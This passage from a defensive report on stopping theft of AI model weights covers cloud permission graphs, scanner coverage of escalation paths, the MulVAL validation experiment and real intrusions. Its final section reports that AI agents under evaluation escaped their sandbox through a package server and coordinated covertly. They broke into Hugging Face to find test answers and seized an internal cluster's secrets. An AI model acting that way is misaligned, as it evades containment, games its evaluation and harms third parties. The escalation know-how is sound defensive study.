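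Moving the decrypt permission closes all 430 routes only if nothing else on them lets a thief bypass the approval. Some routes could stay open if T can take on the new role or run code on a machine that holds decrypted weights in memory, or if anyone on these routes can change the key's access rules or the approval system.

This change could be inconvenient during training, because two people may have to approve decrypting the last snapshot of a job that crashes overnight before it can restart. The developer could let T keep a separate key for snapshots, but all 430 accounts would then have a route to them through T, including to those from late in training.

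### How the cloud combines its policies

Each link depends on whether the cloud platform would let someone use it. SpecterOps describes the decision as a four-part question: can this identity perform this action on this resource in these circumstances? In AWS, the answer can depend on several policies, often managed by different teams.

| Policy | What it is attached to | Can it grant access? |
|---|---|---|
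| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Yes |
| Resource policy | A resource such as a store, key or role | Yes |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | No, it only sets a limit |
| Organisation policy | A whole organisation, a unit within it or one account | No, it only sets a limit |

"Account" here means a section of the customer's cloud with its own users and resources, not a person's login. A large customer may have hundreds.

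AWS refuses a request unless some policy allows it, and an explicit deny in any applicable policy overrides every allow, as AWS (2025) explains. The remaining rules depend on who is asking and where the resource is. Let *D* mean that some policy explicitly denies the request. *O*, *B*, *I* and *R* mean that the organisation policies, boundary, identity policy and resource policy allow it. If there is no boundary, *B* counts as true. The main cases for storage are:

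| Request | Allowed if |
|---|---|
| A role reads a store in its own account, and any grant in the store's policy names the role | ¬*D* ∧ *O* ∧ *B* ∧ (*I* ∨ *R*) |
| A user reads a store in the same account, and any grant in the store's policy names the user | ¬*D* ∧ *O* ∧ ((*I* ∧ *B*) ∨ *R*) |
| A user or role reads a store in another account | ¬*D* ∧ *O* ∧ *B* ∧ *I* ∧ *R* |

These formulas leave out the extra policies that can narrow a temporary session.

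The position of *B* matters because a boundary that doesn't mention the weight store blocks a role named in the store's policy but not a user named there. An auditor who read only the boundary would wrongly conclude that the user had no access.

Reading only the identity policy can cause the opposite mistake. In an example from SpecterOps, the identity policy of a deployment role allows the role to create programs and give them other roles. Together, these would let the deployment role run code under a more powerful role. But its permissions boundary only allows it to create programs, so the route doesn't exist even though no policy contains a deny. If someone later adds the missing permission to the boundary, the route opens without any change to the identity policy.

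SpecterOps says that assuming a role always requires permission from both the identity policy and the role's trust policy. But AWS's rule on direct grants suggests an exception when the trust policy names a user in the same account. If so, AWSHound could miss a real link, and a developer should test this case before relying on the graph.

Encryption keys follow different rules because each key has its own policy, and AWS says that identity policies can't grant access to a key unless its key policy permits it. The default AWS policy for keys created by software does permit it, so taking the decrypt permission away from T may not be enough. Any other role in the account with broad permission to use keys could still decrypt the weights. Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2024) note in *CloudLens* that administrators often grant blanket access to the key service without excluding dangerous permissions.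 For the two-person rule to hold, the key policy should let only the approved role decrypt, and the graph should show everyone who can change that policy.

Nobody could check all this by hand for a large company. Amazon offers a simulator, but according to SpecterOps it evaluates only one action by one identity at a time. AWSHound applies the policies to downloaded data. For an organisation with more than 500 accounts, it produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million links in around 15 minutes of processing.

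### Combining read and decrypt permissions

A thief must both read the stored file and decrypt it, so these steps form an AND node, but an ordinary path search follows only one chain of links. AWSHound's search treats a key as a destination, so it can find one path to the store and another to the key without showing that the same thief can use both.

Let *A*(*u*) be the set of identities that a person *u* can act as, including *u*. If the storage service decrypts files as it delivers them, one identity needs both permissions. The theft is possible if

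∃*r* ∈ *A*(*u*): read(*r*) ∧ decrypt(*r*)

where ∃ means "there is". If the developer encrypts the file before uploading it, the thief can copy it with one role and decrypt it with another:

∃*r*, *s* ∈ *A*(*u*): read(*r*) ∧ decrypt(*s*)

Splitting the two permissions between roles therefore helps in the first case, as long as no role can acquire both. In the second case, it does nothing against a thief who can assume both roles.

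The analyst can calculate the right condition for each person and add the result as a single link, "can take a usable copy". AWSHound already does something similar for account takeovers. An identity that can create a role, give it administrator rights and take it on can control the whole account, so the tool combines those three permissions into one link.

### How many escalation paths the tools find

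A graph can show a route only if the tool that builds it recognises every step. By December 2025, Datadog Security Labs had catalogued 65 "escalation paths", meaning combinations of permissions that let one AWS identity gain more permissions or act as another. Of these, 27 (42%) were not detected by any of the open-source tools it evaluated.

Earlier tests also found gaps. In September 2021, Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* tested four tools on 31 paths, and the tools found between 14 and 22 of them. In April 2026, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* tested five tools on 57 paths, including 32 from Bishop Fox's collection.

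| Tool | 2021, of 31 | 2026, of Bishop Fox's 32 | 2026, of all 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 22 | 14 | 19 |
| Pacu | 21 | – | – |
| Cloudsplaining | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| AWSPX | 14 | – | – |
| Prowler | – | 31 | 37 |
| cloud-audit | – | 28 | 53 |
| CloudFox | – | 1 | 4 |

The last column favours cloud-audit because the test's author maintains that tool and took the other 25 paths from its catalogue, as the article acknowledges. The column for Bishop Fox's 32 paths is fairer. CloudFox's low score means little because the tool is meant to list resources for human testers.

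Prowler found 31 of the 32 paths, and the one it missed was a chain of three role assumptions, much like the route from the build role to T. PMapper found that chain despite its lower score. Prowler's result came from policy checks, and its documentation now also describes graph queries for escalation, which may do better. A developer mapping routes to weights should care more about whether a tool finds such chains than about its total score.

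The scores also depend on the test method. PMapper's score fell from 22 of 31 to 14 of 32, although the two collections are nearly the same. haitmg.pl matched names in each tool's output to determine what the tool had found, and warns that this method is unreliable in places.

Four of Bishop Fox's paths involve SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and training models. In 2021, PMapper found three of them and the other tools found none. By April 2026, Prowler and cloud-audit found all four. These results matter more than most of the others to a developer that uses SageMaker.

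These percentages don't measure what share of the real routes to a company's weights a tool would find. The tests count each kind of path once, however common it is, and they concentrate on reaching administrator access, which a thief in the 430-route example doesn't need. The catalogue also keeps growing. fwd:cloudsec's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026), a conference talk, reports over a dozen new paths that an AI-driven process found and automated tests confirmed.

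### BloodHound beyond Active Directory

BloodHound, from SpecterOps, began in 2016 as a way to map attack paths in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers on a company network. It later added support for Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service. In March 2026, SpecterOps extended the paid version to GitHub, Macs managed through Jamf, and Okta, which lets staff sign in to many services with one account.

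These extensions make it possible to trace routes that cross several systems, like the one from 400 employees to T. *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft* (Kohler, 2026) reports that early testing at a client revealed a path that let any employee with an account provisioned through Okta take over critical GitHub repositories and powerful AWS build roles. Kohler is SpecterOps' chief product officer, and the announcement doesn't name the client or say how many employees had this access. The case supports the idea that a route like the invented one can exist across several systems, but it doesn't show how common such routes are.

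The GitHub extension covers teams, repositories, secrets and the rules that protect branches (separate lines of work on the same code). SpecterOps argues that checking whether branch protection is on isn't enough, because exceptions and other permissions may let people bypass it. The invented developer would also have to check whether the cloud lets every branch use the build role or only branches with reviewed code. SpecterOps documents a graph link from a repository to a cloud identity it can take on, but says its research on GitHub paths is still under way.

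AWS support followed in July 2026. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) says that it covers more than 20 types of resource and over 150 relationships. It also says that extensive analysis keeps false positives "near zero", but gives no test results to support this. The initial services include storage, keys and container clusters but not SageMaker or Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, though the company says it is working on Bedrock. Lagonsin (2026), in *SpecterOps adds AWS & Entra Agent ID to BloodHound*, reports that the same release added the identities that Microsoft Entra gives to AI agents. A developer whose agents can reach the weights would need to include those identities in its graph.

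### CloudExploit and the hypergraph model

An attacker may be able to create new links, so following existing ones isn't always enough. Someone who can edit T's trust policy could add themselves to it, even if they have no route to T today. Kazdagli and colleagues built CloudExploit to find multi-step attacks of this kind.

CloudExploit represents each permission as a short record, such as (T, read, weight store), which means that identity T can read the weight store. A longer record shows that an identity can add a permission, for example that a support manager can let another account assume T. The tool marks one identity as compromised. A planner, software that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, then passes permissions along the links and adds new ones where the rules allow. It looks for the shortest successful sequence, which keeps irrelevant steps out of the result.

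The researchers ran it on the AWS configurations of 14 commercial organisations and found 507 users without administrator rights who could carry out at least one of six types of attack. Most attacks took two or three actions in the model. The six types include deleting data and encrypting it for ransom, so some of the 507 users may not have been able to steal data. At one organisation, many of the users flagged for data theft could reach only synthetic data that developers used for testing.

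CloudExploit found 19 of Bishop Fox's 31 paths, fewer than the 22 that PMapper found in 2021. The researchers had left out the services that the other 12 rely on, including SageMaker, to keep the problem small enough to solve. The planner still ran out of memory on large configurations, so they analysed each account separately and sometimes split the users into groups. If the developer keeps its build system in one account and its weights in another, analysing the accounts separately could miss the route between them.

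The basic model also lets an identity take on only one role per plan. This could exclude attacks in which a thief uses one role to copy an encrypted file and another to decrypt it.

*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) focuses on speed and uses a hypergraph, in which one link can join more than two nodes. A single link might connect a group of employees, a class of storage and the policy that covers them, with a label listing the permissions. To answer a question about access, the software finds where these sets overlap instead of tracing every connection between individual users and resources.

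In a simulation with 4,000 users, the hypergraph took 0.12 seconds to detect privilege problems, compared with 0.45 seconds for a standard graph and 1.2 seconds for a model based on user and resource attributes. Its false-positive rate was 6%, compared with 8% for the standard graph and 18% for the attribute-based model. But the users and policies were synthetic, and the study doesn't measure how many real problems each method missed. The paper also doesn't explain why its worked example, with only 250 users, took 0.3 seconds, longer than the 4,000-user simulation.

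For weight theft, missing a route matters more than saving a second of computing time. The hypergraph's links may be the most useful part of the idea, because a single link could join a role, a store and a key to represent the need for both read and decrypt permissions. Sitharaman and colleagues did not test that use.

### What identity graphs get wrong

An identity may have a dangerous permission and still be unable to use it. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of permission to change the code of small cloud programs, which is useless if no such programs exist and brings no new access if they have no role. The attacker also needs permission to run the new code or has to wait for something else to run it. A tool that ignores these prerequisites reports routes that don't work. Bishop Fox still finds such reports useful as warnings, because a missing prerequisite can appear as the system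 changes.

Other permissions depend on conditions that nobody can check in advance, such as the network address a request comes from or whether the user has just confirmed a login on a second device. Bishop Fox found that none of its four tools handled conditions properly, which can cause false alarms and missed routes. AWSHound treats such conditions as unknown, keeping any allow rule it can't disprove and ignoring any deny rule it can't confirm, so it tends to show too many routes.

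After the developer adds two-person approval, the graph may still show each person eligible for the decrypting role as able to reach the weights alone. This can happen if the approval appears in the policy only as a condition. The analyst should keep the link from each person to the role and mark it as needing two people. Deleting it would hide the route that opens if the approval system fails or if someone can approve their own request.

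Missing data, by contrast, can hide real routes, and AWSHound has several gaps that matter here:

- It doesn't collect assignments from Identity Center, the AWS service that many companies use to give staff access to accounts. Employees who get their access this way could be missing from the graph.
- It doesn't collect storage data unless the user switches that on, so a default run would leave out the weight store.
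- It can't yet draw decrypt links between accounts. If the weights' key is in a separate account from T, the graph will show that T can't decrypt them even if it can.
- It doesn't look inside container clusters, where a training job's own accounts and secrets may be.

The graph usually leaves out suppliers' systems as well. It may show that a supplier can take on a role, but not which of the supplier's employees can do so or how well their accounts are protected. Google Cloud's responders traced 21% of their cases to compromised supplier relationships of this kind.

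A developer can check a tool's logic on systems with known answers. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) offers more than 100 deliberately vulnerable AWS environments for use in isolated test accounts. In one, a chain runs from a user through three roles, and only the last role can read a store directly. The user and the other two roles can still reach the store through the chain, so a tool that lists only the last role fails the test.

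The graph can pass these tests even if the data from the developer's own systems is incomplete. To look for gaps, the developer could pick several people known to be able to reach the weights, including a contractor and someone who works only through the build system, and check that the graph contains a route for each.

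## Testing predicted paths against human attackers

To test how well an attack graph predicts an attack, researchers can record which machines the graph predicts an attacker can take over, let people attack the network, and compare the results. This is a more direct test than checking the graph for routes the developer already knows, which can reveal gaps but doesn't measure how well the graph predicts an attack. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested MulVAL this way in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* and knew of no earlier test of the kind.

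### The experiment with 199 machines

The attacks took place over 48 hours in November 2012, in a test environment of more than a thousand virtual machines. The targets were 199 of these machines, which belonged to eight invented organisations and ran common office and server software. Scripts simulated the staff, sending email, browsing and opening files in patterns that the researchers had copied from 17 real users. Unlike most real staff, the scripts clicked every link and opened every attachment.

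One team of attackers came from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the other from the Swedish Armed Forces. They had to find secret keys hidden in the networks, using only public tools and known exploits. They logged 134 attempts to break in and compromised 40 machines, gaining administrator rights on all of them.

Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL better data than most companies could. They took the accounts and network layout from the files they had used to build the machines, and the permitted connections from the firewall settings. Only the list of flaws came from a vulnerability scanner, Nexpose. MulVAL generated 495,360 attack paths from this data. The table compares its predictions about administrator rights with what the attackers achieved.

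| MulVAL's prediction | Taken over | Not taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |
| All machines | 40 | 159 | 20% |

MulVAL predicted only 6 of the 40 takeovers, or 15%. A random selection of 80 machines would have included about 16 of those taken over. The attackers were also more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had marked as impossible to take over than one it had marked as possible.

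That last comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers built the 199 machines from 88 templates, so they were not separate trials. A single Windows flaw, catalogued in 2008 but missed by the scanner, let the attackers into 24 of the 40 machines they took over. Since MulVAL predicted only six takeovers in total, at least 18 of the 34 misses involved this flaw. The table cannot be read as a success, though it doesn't follow that a defender should do the opposite of what the graph suggests.

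### What went wrong

The attackers got into all 34 missed machines through flaws that the scanner had not reported. Sommestad and Sandström added those flaws by hand and ran the analysis again, but it found only seven of the machines. It still missed the other 27 because MulVAL gave an attacker only an ordinary user's rights for a flaw exploitable over the network, and administrator rights only for a flaw exploitable from within the machine. In reality, all the missed flaws could give administrator rights immediately.

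| Change to the analysis | Takeovers predicted, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Add the flaws that the scanner missed | 13 |
| Add them and correct the privileges they give | 40 |
| Add them and count any ability to run code as a takeover | 40 |

(The paper's conclusion gives the third result as all but one.)

Even for the 13 correct predictions in the second row, none of MulVAL's paths fully matched what the attackers did. In those paths, the attacker either gained ordinary rights and then raised them in a further step, or reused an administrator account from elsewhere. A control that blocked the extra step would therefore not have stopped the real attack.

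The two perfect scores call for some caution because they rely on hindsight, since the researchers added exactly the flaws that the attackers had used. In the last row, MulVAL also marked the vast majority of the machines that the attackers hadn't taken over, so it gave a defender little help in deciding what to fix. The scores show that MulVAL's logic can represent these attacks once it has the right facts, but not whether a company could have collected those facts beforehand.

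The 74 false alarms are harder to explain. In some cases the teams attacked the machine without success, and in others they scanned it and found nothing worth trying. Against these machines they mostly guessed passwords, sent infected attachments or attacked web applications, and rarely tried a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths. With more time, they might have taken over some of these 74 machines.

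### Objections to the experiment

The networks were far more vulnerable than a normal company's, and some machines had not been updated for a decade. Sommestad and Sandström reply that old, well-documented flaws should have made prediction easier. Their reply is a good answer for the missed takeovers but a weaker one for the false alarms, because so many flaws produced more paths than two teams could try in two days.

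The researchers partly attribute MulVAL's misses to the scanner, but MulVAL still missed 27 of the 40 takeovers after they had filled the gaps in the scan. They also consider it fair to test the two together, since attack graphs have repeatedly been promoted by researchers as practical because scanners can supply the data. An earlier study that they cite found that scanners detect only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network, and they saw no reason in it to expect much better from Nessus, the scanner that MulVAL's developers recommend.

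Another objection is that MulVAL only lists what is possible, so a failed attack doesn't prove it wrong. That would excuse the 74 false alarms but not the 34 missed takeovers, which MulVAL had ruled out. Sommestad and Sandström also point out that a tool designed to cover every possibility would have used worst-case assumptions about privileges, and MulVAL didn't.

The attackers chose their own targets, spending hours on some machines and perhaps seconds on others. The researchers concede that randomly chosen attacks might have included more unlikely ones, which MulVAL could easily have classified as impossible. But they consider this a poor explanation for its low accuracy on the attacks that succeeded, and add that real attackers don't choose at random either. The attackers' tools were also limited, but the researchers reply that MulVAL covered published flaws and the teams used published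 exploits, so the two were well matched. A thief after frontier weights may not be so limited. States can find new flaws, and in AISI's December 2026 test AI models found their own way through a network where nobody had planted a route. A graph that contains only published flaws would probably miss more of these attacks than MulVAL missed in 2012.

The experiment tested only one tool, MulVAL. Sommestad and Sandström expect similar results from NetSPA and TVA, which take the same basic approach. That is plausible for the flaws the scanner missed, but the privilege error seems specific to MulVAL, since NetSPA used a trained classifier to determine what privileges each flaw gives an attacker. The experiment is also old, and scanners have changed since 2012. The researchers advise treating the results with caution and call for further tests.

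### Later tests

No comparable test appears to have followed. In *The MAL Simulator* (September 2026), Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues presented software that simulates attacks on a model of a network, and based their model on a real test network. They did not check the simulator's predictions against that network, and wrote that such comparisons have little precedent.

They checked one assumption, that false alarms occur evenly across the network, and found it was wrong. Some attack steps set off more false alarms than others, and the part of the network with the users' machines had more than other parts. In one simulation, each attack step had a 1% chance of being misreported, either by raising an alert when it had not happened or by raising none when it had. The average cost to a simple automated defender was then about ten times higher than with perfect alerts. An attack tree with untested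 values for how likely attackers are to go unnoticed could be wrong by a similar amount.

The closest later study, *Hierarchical Modeling of Cyber Assets in Kill Chain Attack Graphs* (Sadlek, Husák and Čeleda, 2024), built graphs from the recorded network traffic and system logs of six teams defending identical networks in an exercise. It listed 13 goals that matched the attacks carried out in the exercise, then checked how many of them each graph could reach. The graphs for four teams reached four goals each, one reached five, and one reached only one, for a total of 22 out of a possible 78 (28%).

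This figure isn't comparable with MulVAL's 15%. The graphs were built from the exercise's own data, so they were not forecasts, and the researchers counted attack goals rather than machines. They also did not score false paths, although each graph contained between 1,700 and 164,000 paths. The teams' networks were identical, so differences in the data must explain why one team's result was one goal instead of four or five. The researchers suspect that this team's actions left too little data.

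Sadlek and colleagues attribute the other misses to a limited list of flaws and to missing attack techniques. Their rules covered almost 60 techniques and sub-techniques from ATT&CK, the MITRE Corporation's public catalogue of attackers' methods. They cite a survey that found that published MulVAL rules covered less than a quarter of ATT&CK's techniques.

*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) generates graphs for 54 security challenges and compares them with annotated solutions. Every graph reached its goal. The comparison treats any paths beyond those in the solutions as irrelevant. This is a useful check on the software, but in a real network nobody has the solution, and a defender has to spend time on the additional paths.

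### What other kinds of validation can show

Researchers have often checked their models against expert opinion. *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2011) used MulVAL to estimate the chance that an attacker could take over each of seven university servers. One server with 67 flaws in four programs scored 0.99, and another with four flaws in two programs, 0.89. After talking to the system administrator, the researchers decided that this gap was too small, because an attacker who doesn't know a program well may be unable to use any of its flaws. When they grouped the flaws by program, the scores became 0.98 and 0.73.

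The change makes sense and addresses a weakness in multiplying probabilities. If an attacker has a 0.6 chance of exploiting a flaw and must exploit it on two machines, multiplication gives 0.36. But an attacker who succeeds once will almost certainly succeed again, so the true figure is close to 0.6. However, nobody attacked the servers in this study, so it shows only that the new scores agree better with the administrator's judgment, which could be wrong.

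The survey *Quantified security is a weak hypothesis* warned of the risks of relying on methods that nobody had properly validated. More recent work on generating attack trees and graphs has similar gaps. In *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs*, Konsta, Spiga and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 papers by their own count. Their summary table marks nine as reporting experiments, and none had a reproducibility badge, which would indicate that the experiments could be repeated. The experiments did not necessarily involve attacks. The 2006 MulVAL paper, one of the nine, measured how quickly the tool could build graphs. *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation* (2026) notes that a correction to the 2023 survey has been published, so its exact counts may have changed.

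Konsta and colleagues also warn that generated models may mean little to their users, who then have to refine them by hand. Some newer tools partly help by testing whether predicted steps work. *SCyTAG* (2025) carries out the predicted attack in a copy of the relevant part of the network, and can repeat it after the defender has made a fix. *HAVE* (2026) uses a library of tested exploits to check whether a known flaw is exploitable on a particular machine. Both could reduce false alarms like MulVAL's 74. Neither would have found the 34 missed takeovers, because software that replays predicted attacks can't test a path that is missing from the graph.

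### Trees that people draw

None of these tests covers hand-drawn trees. Lallie and colleagues found little research that evaluates or compares the effectiveness of attack trees and graphs, though both are popular.

A developer can roughly estimate how many attacks its analysts miss by asking two groups to draw the tree separately. Suppose one group finds 12 minimal attacks and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second group found half of the first group's attacks. If it also found half of all possible minimal attacks, there are 20 in total (12 × 10 / 6). Together the groups found 16 different attacks, so both missed about four.

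Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two groups work independently and that every attack is equally easy to think of. Colleagues tend to think of the same obvious attacks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The developer should therefore treat four as a minimum and choose groups with different backgrounds.

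### A test that a developer can run

The developer needs to finalize its predictions before the attacks begin. For each machine, account and copy of the weights in the exercise, the analysts record whether an attacker could take it over, from which starting point and with what rights. Anything missing from the graph counts as "impossible", because the developer would have assumed that no route led there. Someone outside the exercise keeps the predictions, along with the data, rules and tool version used to produce them.

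The attackers can steal an openly published model in place of the real weights. It is a good substitute if it has a similar file size and the developer encrypts, stores and serves it in the same way as the real weights. The attackers can then try to compress it, and the organisers can test whether the stolen copy keeps 90% of its exam score, as the root goal requires. Running the exercise on a copy of the network avoids disrupting work, but the results may not apply where the copy differs from the original.

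At least two teams should attack, without seeing the graph or the tree. Their starting points should match the scope, so one might begin on the internet and another with an employee's account. It helps if the teams work in different ways. In the simulations by Nyberg and colleagues, automated defenders did much worse against a type of attacker they had not trained against. The teams should log every attempt, including failures, and record their screens. Sommestad and Sandström found from such recordings that attackers sometimes left failed attempts out of their logs.

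Suppose that the fictional developer runs this test on 120 machines, with these invented results:

| Prediction | Taken over | Attacked without success | Never attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Impossible | 3 | 20 | 67 |

The graph missed 3 of the 12 takeovers, or 25%. With so few takeovers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. Even predicting all 12 would not rule out a substantial miss rate, since a graph that misses 22% of takeovers has a 5% chance of doing so.

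The last column makes a large difference to the other rates. The attackers took over 3% of all the machines marked "impossible" in the graph, but 13% of those they attacked. For "possible" machines, the rates were 30% overall and 53% of those attacked. To fill in the missing data, the organisers can pick some of the untouched machines at random and ask the teams to attack them in a second round. They should report that round separately, because a real thief chooses the targets.

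Overall accuracy is a poor measure for such a test. In the 2012 experiment, MulVAL classified about 46% of machines correctly. A tool that labeled every machine impossible to compromise would have classified about 80% correctly without finding any attack routes.

The analysts should give each takeover a second mark for whether the graph contained the route that the attackers used, because a graph can predict the right machine and miss the route. In the invented cluster with leaves f, g and h, suppose the graph contains only the route through the flaw in the serving program (f, then g), but the attackers replace a program on the storage server (f, then h). The graph would correctly predict that they could take over the serving machine, but patching the serving program would not stop them.

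The organisers can learn more about the values in an attack tree by testing one leaf at a time than by testing whole routes, which rarely succeed. The server route in the running example has a 4% chance of working if nobody interferes, so ten independent attempts would all fail about two-thirds of the time even if every estimate were right. To test a single leaf, the organisers could let a team run code on a serving machine and ask the team to read the weights (b2). If the estimate of 0.5 is correct, about five of ten attempts should succeed, although anything from two to eight successes would be compatible with it.

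After the exercise, the analysts trace each missed takeover to its cause. They add any fact that was missing and run the graph again. If the attackers' route now appears, the input was at fault. If it doesn't, a rule is wrong or missing, unless the developer had deliberately left that kind of attack out. The three invented misses might look like this:

| What the attackers used | Cause | What to do |
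|---|---|---|
| A temporary firewall exception that nobody had recorded | Input | Add it, and find out why the data lacked it |
| Permission to submit jobs, which the graph listed but did not treat as a way to run code | Rule | Write the rule and apply it to every machine |
| A call that persuaded the help desk to reset a login | Scope | Add the step to the tree, or state the exclusion beside the result |

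A miss can have more than one cause. In 2012, 27 of the 34 misses needed both a new fact and a corrected rule, so fixing only the scanner data would have left most of them unresolved. After each correction, the analysts should also count how many more machines the graph marks as "possible", in case it now marks nearly all of them.

The corrected graph will predict the attackers' paths well in the exercise used to correct it. Testing whether it has improved requires comparing its predictions with the results of a new exercise, whose attackers haven't seen the first.

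## Comparing trees with real intrusions at AI companies

In an exercise, the analysts finalize their predictions before the attack begins. Real intrusions come without notice, and none of the companies discussed here has published any attack trees it may have had at the time. The comparison therefore has to start with the intrusion and work back to the tree a competent analyst could have drawn the day before.

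### Judging a tree after the fact

For each intrusion, an analyst can ask:

1. Was the category of attack on RAND's 2024 list?
2. Would a tree drawn beforehand have contained the specific link that the intruder used?
3. Does that answer rely on anything that people learned only from the intrusion?

Almost every intrusion fits at least one of RAND's nine categories. They include running unauthorised code and compromising credentials, and it is hard to think of a network break-in that involves neither. A match is therefore not very informative, and it is even less so for intrusions before 2024, because RAND built the list partly from real cases.

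The specific link is a harder test, and a fair version asks whether the tree connected the forum to staff accounts at all. Nobody would have written a leaf such as "the image library inside the forum software has a memory flaw", since a tree at that level of detail would need many thousands of leaves. To control for hindsight, the analyst can look for dated evidence, such as an old alert, an earlier patch or a setting that anyone in the company could have read.

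| Intrusion | RAND category | Link in an earlier tree? | Does the verdict need hindsight? | Weights reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Unauthorised code, credentials | Probably not in April, but it should have been by June | For April, yes | No reported theft, but OpenAI hasn't said whether they were within reach |
| TanStack packages, May 2026 | Supply chain | Yes, as a general leaf | No | No evidence of it |
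| Hacktron, July 2026 | Unauthorised code, bypassing the main security system | Probably not | Partly | No |
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Unclear | Probably not, and it didn't need to be | Can't tell | No |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Undermining the access control system | Probably not | Partly | Not an AI case |

These cases can't show how often trees miss attacks. Like other incident records, they leave out most failed attempts, so they over-represent routes nobody foresaw.

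### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran as agents, with some safeguards off, in isolated environments with no direct internet connection. They were supposed to solve the test tasks by finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to check whether it held the answers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the platform's forensic report, which covers 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Most of these actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

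OpenAI's own report, from August, and Hugging Face's account show which boundaries gave way:

| Boundary | How the agents crossed it |
|---|---|
| Between the test environment and the internet | They went through an internal server that supplied software packages |
| Between one agent and another | They left messages on the same server, which many of them could reach with one shared login |
| Between Hugging Face's public site and its internal machines | A machine that processes uploaded datasets ran code hidden in one |
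| Between that machine and the rest of Hugging Face | They collected credentials as they went, including a shared one with full administrator rights |
| Around Hugging Face's private code | They used stolen network credentials to join an outside machine to the company's private network |

The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters.

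The package server matters most for judging an attack tree. When an agent tried to reach the internet directly on 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused the connection, but the agent then got out through the package server. A graph of permitted connections would have included both steps of this route, from the test environment to the server and from the server to the internet. MulVAL's method of assuming one hypothetical flaw in each program would then have found the route, even if nobody knew what the actual flaw was.

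However, an analyst drawing a tree could easily have left the route out. OpenAI had set up the server to keep test environments from having to contact public package sites themselves, so the analyst would be inclined to count the server as a defence.

Whether leaving it out was excusable depends on the date. An agent tried to use the server to reach the internet on 8 May and failed. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken over the server with administrator rights, and they rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

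The missing link is obvious mainly in hindsight for a tree drawn in April, but not for one drawn in June, because by then people inside OpenAI had watched agents use it. That knowledge apparently did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

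OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the incident is a weak test of it. Scoring a corrected attack graph on the exercise that supplied the corrections has the same weakness.

Neither company has reported a theft of weights. The agents took data, credentials and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with public models. That is little evidence about whether weights were stolen, since anyone can download those models.

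On 19 July, agents in the same series of tests gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In its report, OpenAI does not say whether any of those secrets gave access to stored model weights, but it says it later moved the research model's snapshots to restricted storage and deleted the copies from their original research locations.

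### Three intrusions into OpenAI

In May 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into widely used software packages, including those of TanStack, a set of open-source tools for web developers. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the attackers compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, got into a limited set of internal code repositories and stole a few credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised production systems or core intellectual property, which presumably includes weights.

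A tree drawn in advance would have done reasonably well here. RAND's list has a supply-chain category, and attacks through public packages were common before 2026, so an analyst could have written the leaf "malicious code in a package that an employee installs" without hindsight. In the running example, it would be another way to achieve a1 (take over an employee's session). No one could have predicted which package or which month, but a defender can limit what a developer's laptop can reach without knowing either.

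The Hacktron case reflects less well on the trees. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, were looking for flaws under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report them. They started with OpenAI's public user forum. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, explains that the forum software relied on an image-processing tool with a serious flaw. The tool's developers had fixed it about a year earlier, but the forum software had not adopted the fix. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers took control of the forum's server. There they found login tokens (strings that prove a user has signed in), some belonging to OpenAI staff. Because of a mistake in OpenAI's sign-on system, these tokens also worked for the employees' ChatGPT accounts, and the researchers used one of those accounts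 to reach an internal code repository.

Deutscher dates this to June, but Hacktron's own post, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), gives 25 July. The later date is more likely because the makers of the forum software fixed the flaw the same day.

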